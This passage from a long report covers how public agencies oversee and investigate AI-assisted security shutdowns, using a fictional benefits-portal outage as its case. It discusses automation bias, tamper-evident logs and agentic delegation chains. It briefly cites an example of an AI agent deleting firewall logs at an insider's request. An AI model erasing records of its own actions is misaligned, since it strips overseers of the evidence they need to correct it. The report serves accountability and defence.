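| Cut a connection that a hospital relies on | The connection, yes; harm to patients, no | Possible danger to life | The hospital's own service owner, case by case |
| Erase and rebuild a server | No, except from backups | Possible loss of data and evidence | Service owner and head of security together, case by case |
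| Act on a system in another country | Uncertain | Unknown to the agency | That country's authorities, under a coalition agreement |

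## Making human approval a real check

Some shutdowns are too disruptive to leave to a standing rule, so a person has to approve each one. That person protects the public only if they can recognise a bad recommendation and are free to reject it; otherwise, the approval step mainly records who to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

### What an approver needs

Five conditions have to hold before it is fair to make an approver answer for a wrong approval:

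- *Time.* The approver can finish the check before the deadline. If a check takes 15 minutes and the procedure allows two, whoever wrote the procedure has in effect decided that nobody will check.
- *Information.* The approver can see the original evidence as well as the AI's account of it, how often such recommendations are right, and which services the action would stop.
- *Competence.* The approver knows the tool and the network well enough to notice an error. An analyst on loan may be an expert on attacks but not know what else depends on a particular server.
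- *Authority to refuse.* A refusal stops the action unless someone more senior overrules it and takes over the decision.
- *No penalty for refusing.* A refusal that lets an attacker in is easy to notice, while one that prevents an outage leaves little trace. An approver who expects blame only for refusals will approve almost everything.

An approver's job can erode their competence. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), which draws together research from medicine, defence and other fields, warns that unclear authority and passive "button-clicking" work make people complacent and less aware of what is happening.

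These conditions correspond to the excuses in Thompson's test. An approver without time, information or competence acts in ignorance, and one who can't safely refuse acts under something close to compulsion. An approver who knows that a condition is missing should still report it, and a manager who then does nothing is more responsible than the approver.

### The workload behind the 28%

Time is often the first condition to fail, and the benefits portal's 28% helps to explain why. As the earlier example showed, a good detector can score this low when attacks are rare. Daily figures that give the same percentage show how much work this creates. Suppose the centre's software records 10,000 events a day, 40 of them attacks. The AI system recommends isolating a machine for 99% of the attacks and, by mistake, for 1% of the harmless events.

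| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends isolation | 39.6 | 99.6 | 139.2 |
| System makes no recommendation | 0.4 | 9,860.4 | 9,860.8 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

About 40 of the day's 139 recommendations (28%) are correct. In general, let *p* be the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the system catches and *f* the share of harmless events it flags. The share of correct recommendations is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

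Reducing *f* helps much more than raising *d*. If the system caught every attack, the share would rise only to 29%, but halving the false flags would raise it to 44%.

Ignoring how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If attacks were that rare among the events in the example, about 1% of the same system's alerts would be correct.

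Reviewing the day's 139 recommendations at 15 minutes each would take about 35 analyst-hours, which is more than four people working eight-hour shifts. They would spend about 25 of those hours on false alarms. At 90 seconds each, one person could finish the list in three and a half hours. The 90-second review in the portal case may therefore reflect the centre's staffing more than the analyst's diligence.

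A better model would help, but small tests can't show how much. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 made no mistakes on 50 harmless alerts in one dataset and caught 96% of the real threats. A system with a true error rate of almost 6% could get all 50 right by luck, and an error rate of 1% is enough to produce the portal's 100 false recommendations a day. A centre has to test the model on thousands of its own harmless events to know *f* well enough to plan its staffing.

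### Automation bias in a nine-country experiment

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the portal analyst did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

Most early experiments on automation bias were small and took place in the United States. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice. The researchers randomly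 varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with the least background in AI to distrust it, people with a limited background to trust it too much, and people with the most to rely on it about as much as they should. The results broadly fit this prediction. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with a peak of 25% for people with more background and 16% for those with the most. If analysts behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them rely on the tool more than they would without the course.

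However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these percentages measure reliance on AI rather than bias. The evidence on experts is also thin, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The participants were members of the public, who had nothing to lose by being wrong.

### What security analysts do with AI advice

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides better evidence for security operations centres. It describes Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent, which sorts suspicious emails that employees report. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. Fifty-two worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

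The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict and supplying a plausible reason. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless.

| Planted error | Missed by analysts who saw the verdict | Missed by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email marked harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |

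The first difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001). Analysts were far more likely to let a dangerous email through when the agent judged it safe. The second difference is not significant (*p* = 0.57), and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison of about 50 people per group can't rule out a difference of 20 percentage points.

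The second row matters more for containment, because a mistaken shutdown starts with a false "malicious" verdict. Whether or not the agent influenced them, the analysts who saw its verdict accepted more than half of these errors and 88% of its correct malicious verdicts. If the portal's analysts performed the same, their approval would raise the share of shutdowns that were justified only from 28% to 39%, and they would reject about one in eight justified shutdowns.

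The analysts were judging emails, so the result may not apply to decisions about shutting down servers. Their pay may also have affected the result. They earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, which gave them a reason to call doubtful emails malicious. A centre that wants fewer mistaken shutdowns should check whether it rewards its own analysts in the same way.

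The agent also helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they reviewed only those it had marked malicious, although most of the gain came from how it sorted the queue. A public body could reasonably want that speed without counting the analyst's approval as much of a safeguard.

### Explanations and summaries

More information doesn't always help an approver. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways to explain AI advice. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, and 78% when they could see what would have changed the AI's advice. A confidence display with an optional written reason did best, at 82%, but the difference between 82% and 78% was not statistically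 significant.

Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. The study was small, and its author works for a security vendor. It also had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show that giving explanations works better than giving none.

AI-written summaries can also leave out details an approver needs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together saved effort and were easier to read. An approver who reads only the AI's version may miss a detail that would have changed their decision.

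Software reviewers have a similar weakness. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways for language models to investigate alerts and found that a model reviewing its own work without a fresh start sometimes added new errors. A separate reviewer that required stronger evidence before closing an alert helped cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. The test involved no human reviewers, but the results support giving approvers the original records and asking for their view before they see the AI's.

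Interviews help explain why people stop checking. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks from language models. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise, habit and persuasive but wrong explanations. Some also thought that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with AI. One manager said that after a tool has worked well for a while, "they skip the review, because it's easier".

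Most interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final judgement to people. That is sensible if a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. But the extra false alarms add to the 35 hours, and tired approvers will then let more of them cause outages. The interviews gathered opinions and didn't measure errors, so they can't show how often this happens.

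### How much review is best?

Approvers also reject some correct advice, so more review can let more attacks through. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model this trade-off and argue that the best level of human review is somewhere between none and all. Their results come from simulations with illustrative detectors and no real analysts.

In the model, software detects 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst reviews a share *r* of the alerts, chosen at random, and the software acts alone on the rest. The analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. The final rates are:

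- attacks acted on = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10*r*)
- harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95*r*)

When all alerts are reviewed instead of 12%, the share of attacks the centre acts on falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, and the share of harmless events it acts on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%.

These figures show a trade-off, but both equations are straight lines. If every missed attack, mistaken action and review has a fixed cost, the cheapest choice is therefore normally to review either everything or nothing. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. At that rate, and leaving out analysts' pay, full review is cheaper than no review unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as a mistaken action.

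Reviewing only some recommendations may be best once analysts tire, because each extra hour of review then makes the rest less accurate. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that they hold accuracy constant. Being able to choose which alerts to review can also favour partial review, since analysts can spend their first hours on the shutdowns that would harm the most people. A centre with 20 analyst-hours for 35 hours of recommendations should therefore fully check the most harmful shutdowns and restrict the software to milder actions elsewhere, rather than rush through everything.

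The assumption that analysts pass only 5% of false alarms is also optimistic compared with the 54% in Bono's trial. A centre should measure its own rate before using the model to set staffing levels.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

When a check fails, the approver is the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and often the people who designed or managed it.

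One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading elsewhere. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged before the accident.

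Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to an inquiry that examines only them and not the designers, managers and regulators.

However, an analyst who had the evidence, enough time and a safe way to refuse, but approved without looking at the evidence, still deserves some of the blame. The five conditions help an inquiry tell that analyst from one who never had a chance to catch the error.

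### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't do so reliably. Green argues that requiring human oversight can therefore do harm before anything goes wrong, because it gives officials false confidence and makes a flawed system look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can then shift the blame to junior staff.

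The portal's system shows how this might happen. Few officials would let software close public services on its own if 72% of its recommendations were wrong. The same system sounds much safer when an analyst approves every shutdown, even if the analyst has 90 seconds to decide and doesn't know how often its recommendations are wrong.

Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could read this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review.

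A survey of policy documents is good evidence of what the policies assume, but weaker evidence that agencies would otherwise have rejected their tools. Full publication could also help attackers if it revealed thresholds or gaps in a network's defences, so an independent body may need to review security tools confidentially. Despite these problems, an agency that relies on human approval as a safeguard should still be able to show how many errors its approvers catch.

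### Can training make approval work?

Some evidence suggests that trained people catch more errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey.

In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

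The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a well-tested source as when it came from one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This is a good reason to show approvers a tool's test results.

The study can't prove that training made the difference, because cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the test three years before they did. Cadets were also no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. In a security operations centre, rejecting correct advice could leave an attacker inside the network.

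Still, the result counts against the view that human checks are bound to fail. It supports training approvers, but a public body can't assume that its staff will do as well as the cadets on a night shift after a hundred false alarms.

### How to tell whether approval is nominal

A public body can start by measuring how often analysts refuse recommendations. At the portal, 72% of recommendations are wrong, so a perfect approver would refuse 72% of them. If analysts refuse only 5%, then about 70% of the shutdowns they approve must be mistaken, even if every refusal was right. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that anyone is checking. If analysts refused 72% at random, only 28% of the shutdowns they approved would be right.

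Review time helps to fill that gap. The centre should measure how long a proper check takes, then count the approvals that took much less time. Averages can hide rushed approvals, because one long investigation can offset a dozen instant ones. Time on screen doesn't prove that the analyst was paying attention. Rajhans suggests recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, and the centre could do the same for the underlying evidence.

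Planting false recommendations is the most direct way to test whether analysts check what they approve. The centre puts one into the normal queue, with the approval button disconnected from the real server, and sees whether the analyst rejects it. Some planted recommendations should be correct, or an analyst could pass by rejecting everything. Analysts should know that tests happen but not which recommendations are tests.

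Two planted errors a day would give the centre 50 results in 25 days and add about half an hour of review a day. If analysts caught 45 of the 50, their true detection rate could still plausibly lie between 78% and 97%, so the centre should keep testing. It should also compare accuracy at the start and end of shifts, since Ndichu and colleagues treat falling accuracy during a shift as one sign of alert fatigue. Managers should use the results to fix staffing, screens and training. If they use the results mainly to punish individuals, analysts will learn to refuse approval whenever they are unsure.

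In the portal case, these results would help the inquiry judge the 90-second approval. If the centre's analysts usually caught planted errors under the same conditions, this analyst should explain the lapse. If the analysts usually missed the errors, the managers knew that approval was nominal and should explain why they still let it close a public service. If nobody had run the test, the managers had no good evidence that the analyst's approval protected anyone.

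## Keeping records and investigating a harmful decision

To judge whether the portal's analyst had a fair chance to catch the error, an inquiry needs a record of what was on the screen, how long the analyst had and what evidence they opened. Such records are harder to keep when AI systems pass work to one another.

### Why agentic AI is hard to trace

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint guidance, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that the structure of an agentic system can hide what caused an action, for several reasons:

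- *Long delegation chains.* A software agent may hand part of its task to another agent, or create new ones that the operator never sees. If the last agent in the chain disconnects a server, its own log may not show who set the original task.
- *Fragmented logs.* Each agent records only its own part of the work, and some of the tools it uses may run outside the monitored system altogether.
- *Outputs that nobody can reproduce.* The same prompt can lead to different actions, because the model's output involves chance and the data around it keep changing. An investigator who reruns the system and gets a different recommendation hasn't shown that the log is wrong.

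The agencies add that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent acts under that agent's identity, so the log entries look legitimate. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Closing a benefits portal is not low-risk, so an agency that lets an agentic system do it should be able to explain why it departed from the advice.

The portal's AI system is easier to trace because it only makes recommendations. But the alert passed through monitoring software, the AI system, an approval screen, a person and a program that cut the connection, and different organisations may hold the logs for each step.

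### What the record must hold

To reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, an investigator needs at least the following.

| Record | What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, threshold, standing instructions, connected tools and randomness settings | Whether a recent change affected the advice, and whether anyone can rerun it |
| Inputs | Everything the system read, with its source | Whether the system misread good data or had bad data |
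| Recommendation | The proposed action, stated confidence and reasons | What the system advised, whatever people remember later |
| Approver's view | A copy of the screen and a list of what the approver opened | Whether the approver could have noticed the error |
| Times | When the recommendation appeared and when the approver accepted it | How long the approver took |
| Identities | Each person and software agent, and who gave each its task | Who acted, and on whose authority |
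| Action | The exact command and the network's response | Whether the software did what the approver had accepted |
| Service effect | Which services stopped, when, and how many people lost access | How much harm the decision did |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design that includes most of these items. Its record of an approval includes the approver's identity, the prompt shown and the time. The paper recommends adding a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since a name typed into a log is weak evidence. But the design's "effects" field covers only technical results, such as an error message, so the service owner has to supply the number of people who couldn't file a claim.

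*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof that one item missing from a log can prevent an inquiry from determining whether someone followed a rule. Checking a record against a rule can show that the conduct complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question unresolved. If the rule depends on a fact that the log never captures, the question always remains unresolved, however many events the log contains. Suppose a centre requires analysts to read the original login record before they isolate a server. If its software logs only the click on "approve", no inquiry can establish from the log whether an analyst obeyed.

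The record should also include refusals and repeated attempts. An approval looks different if the analyst had already rejected the same recommendation twice and the system kept proposing it.

Researchers disagree about whether to save the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the vendor's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, recommends saving all of it, partly because it can reveal an attack on the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also supports saving it but notes that the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. A centre should probably keep it where the contract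 allows, and investigators should use it for leads, not as proof of why the system gave its advice.

### What nobody counted during WannaCry

In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, nobody recorded the effect on services. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, and it hit England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published its inquiry as *Investigation* (2017). AI played no part in the events it describes.

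At least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, suffered disruption. The ransomware had locked devices at 34 of them, while the other 46 reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative, as a precaution, because central advice hadn't arrived in time. Others relied on an infected trust for records or test results. As in the portal case, defensive action caused part of the harm.

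Nobody can say how large that part was. NHS England, which led the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500 from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. It told the auditors it didn't plan to find the true number. No one had counted cancelled appointments with family doctors or ambulances sent elsewhere, and the health department didn't know what the disruption had cost. The report gives no separate figure for appointments lost to precautionary shutdowns, so a reader can't tell whether those shutdowns did more good than harm.

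The auditors had better evidence about duties. They interviewed officials from eight national bodies, visited four trusts and analysed documents and data. They found that NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts in March and April to install the update that would have protected most of the infected devices. But NHS Digital couldn't force them to do so, and the department had no formal way to check whether they had.

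The department also had a plan that assigned roles in a cyber attack, but had never tested it locally. Trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the local police. NHS England's emergency team heard of it at 1:06 pm, and NHS England took charge at 6:45 pm. The National Audit Office could therefore explain why the response was slow without identifying someone at fault in a hospital's IT department.

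The National Crime Agency, which investigated the attack as a crime, had to collect details of devices and network traffic from every site because there was no central record. A coalition centre could face the same problem if each partner keeps its own logs.

### Log size, retention and tampering

The Five Eyes agencies warn that agentic systems produce very large logs, much of them repetitive or loosely structured. But storage is not a good reason to leave containment decisions unrecorded. In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder used 512 bytes per event, or about 5 megabytes for the 10,000 daily events in the earlier workload example. If the centre also saved a megabyte of evidence for each of that day's 139 recommendations, it would need about 53 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. Recording can also be fast. Nian and colleagues cite a tool that checks and records each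 action before it happens, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

Finding the right entry is harder. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of structured fields returned only the relevant match. Structured fields therefore help, though real investigations will be messier because the researchers wrote both the incident and the queries.

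Retention periods are often too short. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored nothing. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to the portal's tool, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack may go unnoticed for six months.

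Keeping all records for years would expose claimants' and employees' personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation. When a containment action interrupts a public service, the extension should start automatically, because the people who would otherwise have to request it may be the ones under investigation.

Logs also need protection from the AI systems whose actions they record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks an AI agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

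Hash chains are a common way to reveal tampering. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an entry breaks its link to the next. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered entries at ten points in a log, the chain alone exposed nine of the changes. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's fingerprint. It also never detected a complete second log with a different history, because a forged chain can be internally consistent.

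They propose grouping entries into batches and publishing each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain, where the log's owner can't change it. With that addition, the system caught every alteration in the test. They accept that a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one beforehand. Coalition partners can agree on such a service or send each other the day's fingerprints.

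None of these methods can prove that a log is complete or true. A fingerprint can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, and an attacker who already controls the computer can write false entries that pass every check. When the centre suspects an intruder, copies sent off the computer before the intrusion are the most reliable evidence.

### Secrecy between allies and vendors

A vendor may hold the model's logs, the host state the network's logs, and a contributing state its analyst's messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping such records coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. A coalition should name that operator, because otherwise each partner may assume that another is doing the job. The contracts and the coalition agreement must also give investigators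 access to the records, since investigators can't count on goodwill after a costly outage.

Encryption can make partners less reluctant to share records. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own key, so a partner can open three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. Investigators can also confirm, without reading a closed entry, that it is unaltered. The protection is weaker if a court orders a partner to hand over the key used to derive all the others in a batch.

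Partners should also decide separately what to keep and what to publish. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone might attack a system just to make its operator reveal secrets in the incident report. Investigators may need the exact detection threshold, but the public report can usually leave it out.

If a partner withholds its logs, technical methods can recover little of the missing information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote each passage. When all the agents' names were removed, the method attributed only 22–24% of the output to the right agent. That level of accuracy might help investigators decide where to look, but it could not justify blaming anyone.

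### From evidence to findings

Someone who took no part in the decision should run the investigation. The order of the steps matters because restoring the service may destroy evidence that later findings depend on.

1. *Preserve the evidence.* Stop automatic deletion, copy the logs and ask the vendor to keep the exact model version. Save the server's memory before anyone restarts it. Interview people soon, before they have discussed the events and settled on a shared account.
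2. *Build a timeline.* Combine the logs and correct for clocks that disagree. Mark what each person knew at each moment, since a fact that emerged at noon can't count against someone who acted at nine.
3. *Test what proper conduct would have changed.* Replace one party's actions with what it should have done, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the outage would still have happened. For an AI system, this means running it many times on the saved inputs, because a single rerun may differ by chance. For an approver, give the same screen and time limit to similar analysts who don't know the outcome.
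4. *Compare conduct with assigned duties.* Use the duties in force that day, as set out in the procedure, the contract and the coalition agreement. If nobody had a particular duty, ask who should have assigned it.
5. *Separate cause from fault.* A party can cause harm while doing its job properly, or break a rule in a way that makes no difference.

The third step can wrongly clear everyone. If two officers each send the command to isolate a server, the outage would still have happened if only one of them had sent it, so the test seems to show that neither caused it. Investigators should then ask whether the outage would have happened if neither officer had sent the command, since on Thompson's account each officer is still a cause.

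The Five Eyes agencies recommend a method called CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Investigators map who was supposed to control what, then ask why each person's actions made sense to them and why the controls failed. CAST is good at finding missing duties and poor information. It is designed not to assign blame, so an inquiry that must also consider discipline needs the last two steps.

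The hardest judgement is whether an error was anybody's fault. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, argues that some harms will result from technical errors for which nobody is to blame. It would be unreasonable to hold users responsible for an error they couldn't detect, or developers who acted in good faith for a problem no one knew about. An undetected error early in a chain of decisions can also mislead everyone who makes the later ones.

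Under Thompson's test, such ignorance is an excuse only if reasonable testing would have missed the fault. At the portal, someone had already measured the 28%. Holland Michel also recommends working out beforehand how the system and its users might fail, and who would be accountable for each failure. If an organisation has done this, its investigators will have much less to argue about in the fourth step.

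### Safety investigations and the search for fault

Aviation separates investigating accidents from assigning blame more strictly than most fields do. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate. It also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings.

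The main reason to keep a safety investigation separate from a disciplinary one is candour. An analyst who expects a disciplinary charge has good reason not to admit approving alerts without reading them, yet that admission may be what the centre most needs to hear. Another reason is fairness, because a safety investigator may be able to compel answers and can report a probable cause, while a person facing punishment should be able to stay silent, see the evidence and challenge it.

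EU aviation law takes a similar approach to everyday reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can be required to report without being punished when they do. The law requires authorities to remove identifying details from reports. Its "just culture" protects people whose mistakes were in line with their training and experience, but not those who were grossly negligent or broke rules wilfully.

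The separation can keep useful evidence from victims and prosecutors, so courts have allowed exceptions. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in England in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked for the accident investigators' material. The High Court released film from cameras in the cockpit but withheld what the pilot had told the investigators. After serious crashes, US Air Force safety investigators similarly pass factual evidence to a separate accident investigation but withhold interviews they conducted under a promise of confidentiality.

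That is a sensible model for a security operations centre. Both inquiries can use the logs, which exist whether or not anyone cooperates. Interviews for the safety investigation should stay out of the disciplinary file, except in cases of deliberate harm. Interviewers must explain this rule and its exception before they start, and in a coalition every partner needs to agree to it. If one partner can use the interview to discipline its own analyst, the host's promise of confidentiality gives that analyst little protection.

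### The benefits portal's log and findings

The log and findings below add details to the fictional case to show how the method works. The outage happens on the day of a filing deadline. The rule-setter is the head of the centre, who signed the response procedure in March.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:05 | Monitoring software flags an unusual login to the identity server | Monitoring log |
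| 09:12:09 | The AI system recommends isolating the server, with 95% confidence | Vendor's log |
| 09:12:30 | The recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, without the 28% figure or a list of affected services | Saved copy of the screen |
| 09:14:00 | The analyst approves without opening the login record | Signed approval |
| 09:14:02 | Software cuts the server's connections and the portal goes down | Network and portal logs |
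| 09:41 | The help desk tells the service owner about the outage | Telephone log |
| 09:48 | The service owner asks the centre to check the alert; the centre logs the request but assigns it to nobody | Case file |
| 14:43 | An analyst on the next shift begins the check | Case file |
| 15:05 | The analyst finds that the login was a scheduled backup | Case file |
| 15:14 | An engineer reconnects the server and the portal reopens | Network and portal logs |

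The vendor's clock was 2 minutes 40 seconds fast, so its log originally put the recommendation at 09:14:49. Without a correction, the analyst would seem to have approved the shutdown 49 seconds before the system recommended it. Investigators found the discrepancy by comparing the times that the vendor's server and the centre's network had recorded for the same message.

| Party | Conduct | What proper conduct would have changed | Finding |
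|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Approved in 90 seconds; the procedure allowed two minutes and didn't require reading the login record | A refusal would have prevented the outage, but 17 of 20 similar analysts also approved | A cause, without serious fault |
| Rule-setter | Had a report with the 28% figure, but let a lone analyst isolate the server and assigned nobody to check afterwards | A check beforehand would have prevented the outage; one straight afterwards would have cut it to about half an hour | A cause, and the most serious fault |
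| Service owner | Never answered a request in March to estimate the cost of an outage | Three other service owners answered, and the centre now needs their consent on busy days | Probably a cause, with a lesser fault |
| Vendor | Replaced the model nine days earlier without the notice its contract required | Probably nothing: the old model recommended isolation in 93 of 100 reruns and the new one in 96 | At fault, but probably not a cause |
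| Contributing state | Lent the analyst, and blacked out some of the analyst's messages with home that morning | Unknown, because an order from home might explain the approval | No finding yet |

The head of the centre is accountable for most of the outage's length as well as its start. The check took 22 minutes once someone began it, and reconnecting the server took another nine. If the procedure had assigned the check immediately, the portal would have reopened after about 31 minutes. Assuming claimants arrived evenly through the six hours, about 3,400 would have been unable to file instead of 40,000.

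The vendor might object that an inquiry shouldn't criticise a breach that changed nothing. The agency might reply that, with proper notice, it would have suspended the tool and tested the new model. The records weaken this reply, because the centre had kept the tool running through four earlier updates that it knew about. The agency can still enforce the notice clause, but it has a poor case for making the vendor pay for this outage on the basis of the missing notice.

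The contributing state says it gave the analyst no orders. Investigators can use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the messages, but not to learn what the hidden passages contain. A reader cleared by both governments could settle the question without publishing the passages. The answer also affects which state is responsible for the approval under international law.

The portal's log lists the accounts that tried and failed to sign in during the outage. The agency should preserve that list with the rest of the evidence, because it is the best guide to who missed the deadline.

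## Answering to the people and institutions affected

In this fictional case, one of the 40,000 people who couldn't file on the portal was a woman who first tried at 10:20 a.m. on the day of the deadline. She tried again at 2 p.m., worked from 3 p.m. until after the midnight deadline, and filed the next morning. The agency rejected her claim for that month as late, so she lost €700 in benefits. She also paid €200 in overdraft charges and late rent fees.

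She can recover the €700 if the agency treats her claim as having arrived on time, which it can do without anyone being found at fault. The €200 is compensation, so she will usually have to prove fault to get it.

### Restoring the lost month

She starts by complaining to the agency and asking it to accept the late claim. British rules for Universal Credit show how a no-fault remedy can work. They allow a claim to be backdated by up to a month if the official computer system was down and the claimant couldn't reasonably have claimed earlier. An official applying such a rule needs to know when the portal was down and what the claimant did, but not why an analyst approved the shutdown.

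The GDPR lets her get evidence by asking the agency for a copy of her personal data, including the record of her failed sign-ins. The agency normally has a month to reply. Its best argument is that the portal reopened at 15:14, almost nine hours before the deadline. She was at work by then and nobody had told her the portal was back, so a sensible official would accept her claim. Someone who had the evening free would have a weaker case.

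The agency would do better to extend the deadline by a few days for everybody than to wait for complaints. Deciding 40,000 requests at 15 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. An extension limited to people on the list of failed sign-ins would miss first-time claimants without an account, and people who didn't try because they heard that the portal was down. Some people who would have been late anyway would benefit, but most of the money is what the agency would have owed if the portal had worked.

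If the agency refuses, she can in many countries ask a tribunal to decide the benefit claim afresh. She can also go to an ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies for free. Ombudsmen look for maladministration, such as ignoring evidence or failing to give reasons, and most can only recommend a remedy. In March 2024, for example, the British ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 to women whom the DWP had told too late about a rise in their pension age. That December the government apologised but refused to pay.

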